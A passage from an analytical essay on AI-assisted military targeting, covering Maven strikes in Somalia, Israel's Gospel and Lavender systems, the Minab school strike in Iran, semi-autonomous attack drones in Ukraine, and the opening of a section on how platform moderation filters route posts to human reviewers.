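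Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of its information from before 2019. The change of collector partway through the second period could have raised or lowered the counts.

The study works better as a reply to those who promised that AI would make strikes safer. Palantir told Shabibi that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but nothing in the Somali record supports this. Maven was meant partly to find more targets faster, and such a system can raise the death toll even if each nomination is as accurate as before. Some evidence also suggests that the military treated Somalia as a place to experiment. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that it was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

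### The Gospel and Lavender

Most public knowledge of Israel's targeting systems comes from two investigations by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The first, published in November 2023, described the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. A former intelligence officer told Abraham that it had made possible a "mass assassination factory". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, had said earlier that year that intelligence staff once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war.

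Lavender, the subject of the second investigation in April 2024, marks people. Abraham based his account on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system rated most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and that it had marked as many as 37,000. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. After that, by this account, officers could adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name.

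One officer, quoted by Airwars, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". He mainly checked that the target was a man. This catches only the errors that put a woman on the list, so it would miss a man wrongly listed because of his phone or his cousin.

If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real link to a militant group. But the sample was checked for that link, which a person can have without being a fighter. One source told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers, whom the developers counted as Hamas operatives because Hamas ran the ministry that employed them. A model trained on those labels could match them closely and still pick out people whom the law protects.

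Abraham's sources also said that in the first weeks of the war the army was prepared to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians alongside a junior militant, and that on several occasions commanders accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior one. Since Lavender mostly marked junior men, and the army often struck them at home, a strike on a wrongly marked man could kill his whole family.

The army denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and army directives.

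Later evidence supports parts of Abraham's account. Within days of the denial, The Guardian published a video of a 2023 talk in which a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described how his team used machine learning to find Hamas members in 2021. The team calculated features, ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the decisions. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, and the army acknowledged that its rules had changed. The figures of 20 seconds, 37,000 names and 10 per cent still depend on what the six officers said.

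The army's account and the officers' account conflict less than they appear to, because an army can require an independent examination in its directives while its analysts, with dozens of names to get through each day, spend seconds on each. Records of how long analysts took and how often they rejected a name would do much to settle the matter, but the army has not published any.

### Whether an approver can weigh a target profile

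Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) that giving approvers more time might not be enough. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. Villar points out that these judgements depend on circumstances. For example, a civilian who takes part in fighting loses protection only while doing so, so the approver needs to know what the person is doing now. But a target profile contains the features that the software found useful for sorting people, and the software removes the context that gave the raw information its meaning when it creates the profile. The approver therefore authorises a result that they can't assess.

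Villar objects to software that generates the profile, but not to software that collects and displays information and lets people work out for themselves who may be a target. In practice, many systems do both. The analyst in Airwars' story can open the posts and call records behind Christo's score, but the three-minute limit and her dependence on the translation stop her from using them. With two hours and an interpreter, she might well reach her own judgement.

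The argument is also stronger for some targets than for others. A radar or a warship is a military target whatever its crew is doing, so a profile that identifies it correctly omits little that affects its status. When the software picks out a man by his contacts, the profile may omit almost everything that matters legally. Even for a warship, the approver has to know who is nearby.

A score built from hundreds of features may have no explanation that a person could check. People also pass on thin descriptions, as they did at Uruzgan, but an officer can telephone an analyst and ask why he thinks a man is a fighter.

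Davidovic expects this to get worse as armies adopt agents, language-model systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. An ordinary fusion system processes the data it receives, whereas an agent can decide which sensor to consult next, interpret conflicting reports, and stop when it has enough to recommend a target. She worries that a person then neither defines the target in advance nor really confirms it, because the agent has interpreted the data before anyone looks. She concludes that armies can't justifiably use such agents for data fusion or battle management in lethal operations under foreseeable conditions. She also acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have got with these agents, which may not yet be in service.

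The best argument for decision-support systems is that they save time, which people could then spend on judgement. Sankar, who is selling one such system, claims that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Assuming eight-hour days and ten working days, that is a drop from about four hours of staff time per strike to about 14 seconds. Much of the old work was presumably clerical, and other people still review the plan. But if the saving is anywhere near that large, commanders could use a fraction of it to examine each target more closely than before.

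Software could also help with the checking. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others familiar with the Iran campaign, who say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets and much less to recheck fixed targets already on its lists. They think a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search might have revealed the school in Minab that an American missile hit on the first day of the war. A system that looked for schools, clinics and recent building work near every nominated target would give the approver some of the context that Villar finds missing.

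Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, wants Western governments to redesign oversight along these lines and to agree now on which judgements people must make. He notes that under British doctrine, a legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser assesses whether it would be wise. A profile that ranks a man by his contacts is even less useful for judging whether a strike is wise than for judging whether it is lawful.

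Whether any of this happens depends on how commanders use the time they save. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025, said the system built under him could attack over a thousand targets every 24 hours, "with the capacity to do even more". Public sources so far contain many figures for how many more targets these systems allow, but none showing how much more time people now spend on each target.

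## The Minab school strike, check by check

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The U.S. Navy launches Tomahawks from ships and submarines, and they can fly to coordinates that staff chose beforehand. Although this was not a drone strike, drone strikes depend on the same kind of process, in which software helps prepare targets and people approve them. Few failures of that process are as well reported as this one.

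### The dead and the inquiries

A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, puts the total at no fewer than 168 people, so somebody may have mistaken a total of 168 for the number of children. In a July letter to Hegseth, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reported figures of about 120 children and at least 175 people killed. The lowest count, 156, comes from Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* gives his breakdown: 120 pupils,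 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to collect their children, a school driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic, and a teacher's unborn child.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, but press accounts differ on which one. EconoTimes quotes a finding that the attack was directed at a civilian object, while Hindustan Times quotes a finding of "indiscriminate attacks" that covers both Minab and a second strike at Lamerd. Legally, the first offence concerns what the attackers aimed at, while the second concerns a failure to distinguish civilians from military targets.

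Almost everything publicly known about how the school got onto a target list comes from leaks. In March the Pentagon, having more or less concluded that American forces had made the mistake, opened a formal inquiry into how it happened, NPR (2026) reported. An officer from outside Central Command, the headquarters running the war, submitted a first version in April. Bloomberg later reconstructed the failure from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, some of them involved in the inquiry. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a further Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted it withheld until after the 3 November elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

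Central Command also held off on a standard review. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) almost always examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but Cohen's sources said that as of early July nobody had asked it to. An official told Cohen that the independent inquiry took the place of this review. This explanation has some merit, because the DIA had supplied the faulty data and would have been examining its own work. But Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry learned from its interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

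### How a school stayed on a military list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual input and whose replacement is years behind schedule. When the war began, the school's entry still classified it as military. The New York Times (2026) reports that the DIA passed this label to Central Command, whose officers used the outdated data to set the coordinates for the strike.

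Anyone who compared old and new satellite pictures could have seen the change. The Times found that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. Later pictures showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Yet according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the officers who prepared the target reportedly used imagery about seven years old that did not show a school. This is odd, because commercial pictures from 2018 already showed a football field and markings for children's games. Either the military's picture was older or less clear than reported, and the reviewers lacked information, or somebody looked at it and failed to recognise a school through lack of skill or care.

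In 2019 one analyst did notice that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the target database. Reviewers looked at the site again several times in later years and left the entry unchanged. The analyst had the information and evidently the skill to interpret it, but no effective way to change the entry. Kaine (2026), one of the senators, has asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for raising a concern about a target and what happens afterwards. At Uruzgan, too, a screener's correct observation never reached the officer who ordered the attack. The later reviewers are harder to excuse, because even if they couldn't see the note, they could have asked for a recent picture.

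### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. This pace doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because staff prepare targets in advance and many people work on them at once. The United States had been developing plans and targets for a war with Iran for decades, and planners added hundreds more locations in the weeks before the attack. If 100 analysts had spent three eight-hour days on 1,000 targets, for example, each target would have had almost two and a half hours of somebody's time.

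The true figure is not public, but planners clearly had less time than usual. According to The New Indian Express, Bloomberg's sources said that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war and left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Bloomberg reported that the school's site was among those Maven recommended for the first day, and that the software cut the time needed to draw up a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Producing lists faster gives reviewers more entries to examine, and they had only days to do it, though it need not shorten the examination of each entry.

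Some staff at Central Command also seem to have expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, according to officials familiar with the inquiry. Maven did not perform that check. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality, but pointed out that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract requires.

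Palantir's denial and the officials' account can both be true. The software may have worked as specified while the people using it relied on a safeguard that nobody had built. They lacked information about the tool as well as the school, and a reviewer who thinks software has already searched for stale data has less reason to look for it. After the strike, Palantir developed tools for Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it. These tools suggest that such a check was feasible, though they don't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

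The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about outdated intelligence. Senior officers received messages that the targets "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams, but put them on the strike list anyway. Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". It is unclear whether the platform was Maven itself or a separate system.

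An alert like this shows only that a file is old. Many of the files on Iran were old, so the alert may not have made the school stand out. But the commanders could have held back the flagged targets until somebody had checked them. They were short of time mainly because their own government had chosen when to attack. If CNN's sources are right, people did exercise judgement at this point, by deciding for many targets at once that speed was worth the risk of using an old list.

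### The last reviews and the approval

The target then went to intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, legal advisers and commanders. Bloomberg's sources said confidence in the military classification remained high throughout. The reviewers' agreement meant little because they were all relying on the same entry.

American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional, separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command requested it. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers usually look over targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can ask for software that compares old and new images in detail. Reviewers who had only the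 outdated file would have had little reason to ask for the comparison.

The people doing this work may also have been too few and too inexperienced. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could already barely find people to fill its posts.

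Earlier reforms had given commanders teams to advise on the civilian surroundings of a target, as Human Rights Watch (2026) notes. By the time of the strike, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. The Pentagon's own watchdog found that none of the required measures to reduce civilian harm had been fully implemented across the department, as The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) reports. Ten people could not have studied 1,000 targets closely in a few days, but they could have started with the buildings nearest to homes and streets, looking for the kind of evidence that everyone else missed. Because nobody carried out this check, it met none of the four conditions for judgement.

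The lawyers should have been able to stop the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have been removed from the target list. But lawyers who read that a building is part of a naval base will assess whether it is legal to strike a naval base.

Approval usually falls to a three-star commander, or to someone more senior if the target is sensitive. Who approved this strike is not public. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Cooper has said that humans always do. Petraeus was giving his own assessment and Cooper was describing a general rule, but none of the leaks contradicts them. The approver presumably had the authority to refuse the target, but did not know it was a school, which would have made refusal the obvious choice.

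A drone strike would normally have included one more check, because the crew watches the target before firing. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264, and parents were arriving to take them home. A drone crew might have seen them on camera, but it might also have missed them, as the observers in Kabul missed the evidence of children two minutes before the launch there.

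### Whether it would have happened without AI

The strike would probably have happened without AI if the database and deadline had been the same. The site's database entry was out of date by 2016, a year before Project Maven began. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site was not already on a target list. Officials briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The newspaper also reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Maven recognises objects less reliably than human analysts, who are right 84 per cent of the time according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, but nothing suggests that a detection error put the school on the list.

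The same mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 a strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and misidentified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

Some evidence points the other way. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Without Maven, planners might also have produced a shorter list for the first day and had more time for each entry. But the IRGC's navy was a top target, so a shorter list would likely still have included the base next to the school, and with it the school building, which was still recorded as part of the base.

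AI more plausibly reduced the chance that somebody would catch the error, since staff relied on software for a check it did not perform. Staff might have missed the error anyway, as reviewers had already passed the site several times before the war. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for a person to examine. Such a comparison would have had a good chance of catching the error in Minab, where even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

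## Drones that complete an attack without their operator

A drone crew that sees a child walk up to a target can call off the attack only while its signal reaches the drone. In Ukraine the signal often fails because both armies jam each other's drones by broadcasting strong radio noise on the frequencies that connect a drone to its pilot or to navigation satellites. Russian units place small jammers around their most valuable equipment, so pilots can lose video and control just before impact. These jammers have a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disable Ukrainian drones.

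*Terminal guidance* is onboard software that steers a drone over this last stretch to the target, with or without a radio link, so the attack can continue where the jamming is strongest. The armies also want it because drone operators have become targets themselves. The Cipher Brief mentions a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and CSIS found that people can learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less, while flying a small attack drone by hand takes long practice.

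Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Some trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and controls, which jammers can't interrupt. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine both turned to such drones in 2024 and early 2025, while they were having trouble with machine vision. The cable limits the drone's range, but the pilot stays in control until impact. According to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026), Russia also connects drones so that they can relay one another's signals, which makes the link harder to cut.

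### The last human decision

Pilots fly the simplest attack drones, known as first-person-view (FPV) drones, all the way to impact, watching through the drone's own camera. The pilot can turn away until almost the moment of impact, for example if a soldier raises his hands or a truck turns out to be an ambulance. However, CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, so the pilot sees the target as it was slightly earlier. If jamming cuts the link, the pilot can neither abort nor complete the attack. The drone usually crashes or flies on blind, and it may still hurt somebody where it comes down.

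With terminal guidance, the pilot finds and confirms a target on the video, and the software then locks on to that part of the image and follows it. The pilot makes the last choice of target at lock-on. Bondar's interviewees said this worked from about one kilometre away in combat and two in good conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to reach a stationary target one kilometre away, and longer if the target is driving away.

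The pilot can intervene during those seconds only if the link survives and the design allows it. CSIS describes one widely used system that lets the pilot make small corrections after lock-on if the signal survives. This is less control than being able to call off the attack, but the report also finds that Ukrainian practice generally allows operators to override autonomous functions. Once the link is lost, the pilot can neither correct the aim nor call off the attack, and the drone continues towards whatever it is tracking.

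A soldier who surrenders during the approach is no longer a lawful target, but software that only tracks a shape will keep tracking him after he raises his hands. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. In places like that, a soldier may have nothing to surrender to but a drone's camera, which helps him only if somebody is watching the video. The software will also keep tracking a truck when a civilian runs up to it. If the pilot mistook a farmer's van for a military one, terminal guidance makes the drone more likely to hit the farmer.

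A drone's target lock can fail, so that it hits something its crew did not choose. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, locked on to an armoured vehicle that the drone's crew had picked, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

In the most autonomous arrangement, an operator sets an area and a type of target, such as armoured vehicles, and the software selects the individual target. The Harpy has long selected radars this way. The last human decision comes at launch, or when the operator hands over control near the area. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those whose user doesn't know the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. By the time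 the drone arrives, a bus may be parked where a convoy had been. Without a communications link, nobody can abort the attack. A designer can program the drone to give up after a time limit or outside a boundary, but this covers only the situations that somebody foresaw.

A drone that selects targets also has to determine whether an object is military, which the pilot does in the other arrangements. One Ukrainian product in the CSIS report can recognise tanks, artillery, infantry, and civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers also travel in cars and minivans, and as with Maven's detections, a correct label doesn't show who is inside.

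Drones can also fly without a pilot while people make the entire choice of target. When a drone follows a pre-programmed route to fixed coordinates, staff have chosen the target beforehand, as they chose the building that the Tomahawks hit at Minab. An attack without soldiers on the ground is not necessarily autonomous either. In December 2024, Ukrainian operators remotely steered dozens of ground robots and drones in an attack on Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, without infantry.

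### Hit rates

The most striking evidence for the new guidance comes from CSIS, where Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Her figures come from interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers rather than from trials, though several interviewees from different organisations agreed that the numbers were right. The report was out by June 2025, so the equipment it describes is now more than a year old.

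People who build or buy these systems have reasons to remember them as successful, and they may all be repeating the same figure. The comparison also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told Bondar that most FPV missions succeeded 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reached 30 to 50 per cent. Compared with those pilots, guidance would raise the success rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, a much smaller gain. Much of the benefit may come from making average pilots nearly as good as the best ones.

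CSIS also reports that units that once used eight or nine drones per target need only one or two with autonomous navigation. This is consistent with the reported success rates, since an army would need about eight drones per hit on average at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. However, all these figures come from the same set of interviews.

The interviewees also defined a hit loosely. Current systems get a drone within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", meaning it will probably hit the tank or trench but perhaps not the weak point. A hit rate also does not show whether the target was the right one, because a strike still counts as a hit if the pilot locks on to the wrong vehicle and the drone destroys it.

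A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years was much less impressed, calling it "raw" in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said that it worked only moderately well on front-line drones and had trouble following moving targets. He also said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres, half the distance at which CSIS's interviewees claimed to be locking on. Different cameras and products could explain some of the gap, but neither side has published test data.

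Ukraine's defence ministry has since set its own standard. In its September 2026 tests, each drone had to find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and lock on from 500 metres or more, then hit it with no help from the pilot. The ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, Hindustan Times reports. That could mean better drones or ten times as many of them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules, told The Strategist that the industry needs standard benchmarks for battlefield performance. He presumably expects his own product to do well, but he is right that buyers can't compare systems without such benchmarks.

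Recognition is harder to assess than steering. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the ministry's AI centre, claims that software detects roughly 70 per cent of enemy hardware in the video that Ukrainian drones send back to Delta, the army's battlefield-management system. That figure doesn't measure how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes an anonymous officer in Ukraine's drone forces who said that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could see. When the software only assists a pilot, missing a tank wastes one flight at most, but a drone searching on its own may fly past the tank and attack the next object that scores above its recognition threshold.

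### Reports of drones choosing their own targets

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets by themselves and still relied on people to do it. It also found that neither army had deployed AI drones at scale. The same paper described a possible exception, a Russian drone, probably the V2U, observed by a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist. The drone reportedly found and selected targets by itself and needed no operator to authorise the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. The specialist described what the drone could do but did not identify a strike in which nobody had chosen the target.

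In June 2026 a report emerged that, during a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, ten drones cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without any human decision. The only source so far is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, since its official position is that it doesn't field such weapons. Outsiders might never be able to check the claim, because a drone with no link may leave no video or operator's log.

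The best-documented case happened in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that a Russian Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian commanders and investigators said operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would choose a target, most likely propane tanks. On the way it struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there.

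The evidence that nobody was flying the drone is fairly strong, if the officials described it accurately. The drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and none of the half-dozen in this group was transmitting. Investigators found an unencrypted commercial Nvidia minicomputer, so they could examine the terrain images used for navigation and the code specifying which objects to attack. But the account depends on officials of a country at war with Russia. They showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an exiled Russian news outlet, notes that the article it summarises doesn't show the drone that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its own, but this doesn't establish what the software did. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports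 the same investigation without independent confirmation.

People had already chosen the petrol station as the target, although press reports call this drone fully autonomous. The software only had to choose a point within the station, a narrower task than searching a district for the right kind of vehicle. The three people died because the drone failed to clear a building, not because the software mistook them for a target. A piloted drone might also have hit the building, though a pilot who saw the wall or the people in time could have turned away. Had the drone worked as planned, it would have hit propane tanks at the station. Local officials say that Russia was deliberately aiming at civilian objects in these tests, as well as at military recruitment centres.

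Ukraine has run similar tests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tried a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. This is much better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure because he described his own government's tests on the record. Meduza adds that nobody has reported any deaths from the tests.

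### Ten thousand Hornets

Ukraine's mid-range campaign involves far more drones than the tests do. Rozouvan (2026) reported for the defence publisher Janes on 2 September that Ukrainian forces had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against Russia in three months, or more than 100 a day. The Hornet is American-made and has a range of over 200 kilometres. An unnamed defence source gave Janes the figure and said that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. For comparison, CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built almost two million drones in total.

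"AI guidance and targeting" could mean that an operator picked each truck and the software followed it, or that the software picked the truck. Janes's reference work describes the Hornet's optical system as capable of autonomous detection, tracking and engagement, but that doesn't show how it was used, and the source didn't say who chose the targets.

Ukraine's defence ministry has explained that operators fly a mid-range drone to a designated grid square, after which onboard systems take over navigation and targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The software recognises military equipment, automatically places a tracking marker on a valid target and guides the drone into a dive. If nobody looks at the marked vehicle before the dive, the operator has chosen only the grid square and left the choice of vehicle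 to the drone. The ministry has also said that a human decides whether to use the technology, but that would be true whether or not anyone checks the marked vehicle.

Software may therefore have selected the target in thousands of these strikes, or in hardly any. Finding out would require knowing whether operators still had video when the drone marked a vehicle, and how often they rejected the selected target.

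Defenders evidently believe that software recognises objects during a drone's approach, which is some indirect evidence that it does. Russian troops have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse recognition software, and people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks. But the stripes might also confuse a drone that is only following a target its pilot chose, so they don't show whether the pilot or the software chose the target. It is also unclear what a confused drone attacks instead.

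Reports of wrong strikes also don't establish whether a pilot or the software selected the target. Life.ru, a Russian tabloid, reported that a Hornet hit a car in the Kherson region and injured a woman and her 19-year-old son. It also quoted Yuri Knutov, the director of an air-defence museum, who alleges that the drones carry images of school buses and medical vehicles and attack them when no military target is nearby. His claim is unverified and comes from one side of the war. Even if the drone did hit the car, the report doesn't establish whether it was aiming at something else.

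### Whether human approval is already dead

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point, Michael Carey declares the requirement that a person approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead". He argues that approval needs a working communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He proposes that commanders set limits on autonomy in advance for each area of the battlefield and be answerable for those limits.

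He acknowledges exceptions for drones on fibre-optic cables and for places where nobody is jamming. His main example also doesn't fully support his headline. He writes that the human contribution often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. But a pilot who finds a vehicle on live video and locks on to it has approved a strike on that vehicle, and has probably exercised more judgement than an analyst who confirms a name on a list in 20 seconds. The pilot has, however, lost the chance to reverse the decision. Artillery crews never had that chance, but they don't usually watch an individual soldier before firing.

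People who build and fly the drones give a more modest account. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts for an article on killer robots, which was online by April 2026, and concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", described what exists now as "task-level autonomy", in which software handles tracking, navigation or the final approach. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said automatic decision-making was still missing. Jack's colleague "Walrus" thought both sides already had the capability but rarely used it, and he expected this to change within 18 months.

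Most of the evidence supports the operators' account of the period they described. Since then, Russia has begun its tests in Zaporizhzhia, Fedorov has disclosed Ukraine's tests in Crimea, and the Hornet campaign has grown much larger. Carey may prove right about mid-range drones, which fly too far to be controlled by cable and often hunt moving vehicles. For the FPV drones that both armies use along the front, it is more accurate to say that a person still chooses the target but is increasingly unable to reverse that choice.

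### Whether better guidance means fewer stray hits

Kramer reports that some experts would even require AI in future weapons. They argue that a weapon that can examine its target before striking, even imperfectly, is safer than an unguided bomb or an artillery shell. The comparison with shells is strong, because an army that would otherwise bombard a village to destroy one vehicle will probably kill fewer people with a guided drone.

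The CSIS hit rates also imply far fewer misses. If 15 per cent of manually flown drones hit and 75 per cent of guided ones do, an army that needs 150 hits must launch 1,000 manual drones, of which 850 miss, or 200 guided drones, of which 50 miss. If pilots choose the wrong vehicle one time in 20, seven or eight of the 150 hits destroy the wrong vehicle in both cases, because terminal guidance doesn't correct the pilot's choice. But if the army launches 1,000 guided drones because they work so well, 750 hit, and 37 or 38 of those hit the wrong vehicle.

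The risk to civilians also depends on where the drones fly. A manual drone that crashes in the ruined land along the front is unlikely to hit a civilian, but a guided drone can reach a supply road used by buses and private cars 150 kilometres behind the front. When the software also picks the target, the equivalent of the one-in-20 figure would have to count the software's mistakes instead of the pilot's, and neither army has published such a figure.

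## How platform filters decide, and which posts reach a person

Unlike the Russian and Ukrainian armies, large online platforms have to report how often their software is wrong, at least in the European Union. The Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires them to report how many posts they act against and how they use automation. These figures give outsiders some idea of how likely a human moderator is to see a given post.

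### From upload to outcome

When a user uploads a picture or video, software usually first compares it with material the platform has already banned. It computes a short code from the file, called a hash or fingerprint, and looks for it in a list. Some hashes change completely when a single pixel changes, while others still match after someone crops or compresses the picture. Matching suits images of child sexual abuse because they are illegal whatever the caption and people share them repeatedly. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent an American clearing house more than 2 million reports of shared or re-shared abuse images and videos, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Ideally, a person has judged the banned file once, and the software repeats that decision for every copy.

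A fingerprint can't identify a new picture or an original insult, so classifiers score posts that don't match a known fingerprint. A video platform can run separate models on the images, soundtrack and text, each producing its own score, say from 0 to 1. Some platforms are also starting to use large language models, which can take the written rule as input along with the post.

Under the two-threshold design described earlier, the software then removes the post, queues it for a reviewer or leaves it up. The reviewer is in the loop only if a queued post stays hidden or untouched until they decide.

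Platforms can also limit how many people see a post. In a filing with California's attorney general, TikTok describes making some videos ineligible for recommendation. Users can appeal this decision, as they can a removal. Advertisements get a stricter procedure, and Meta automatically holds each one for 24 hours while software and reviewers check it. A platform could treat ordinary posts the same way, but few users would accept waiting a day to publish.

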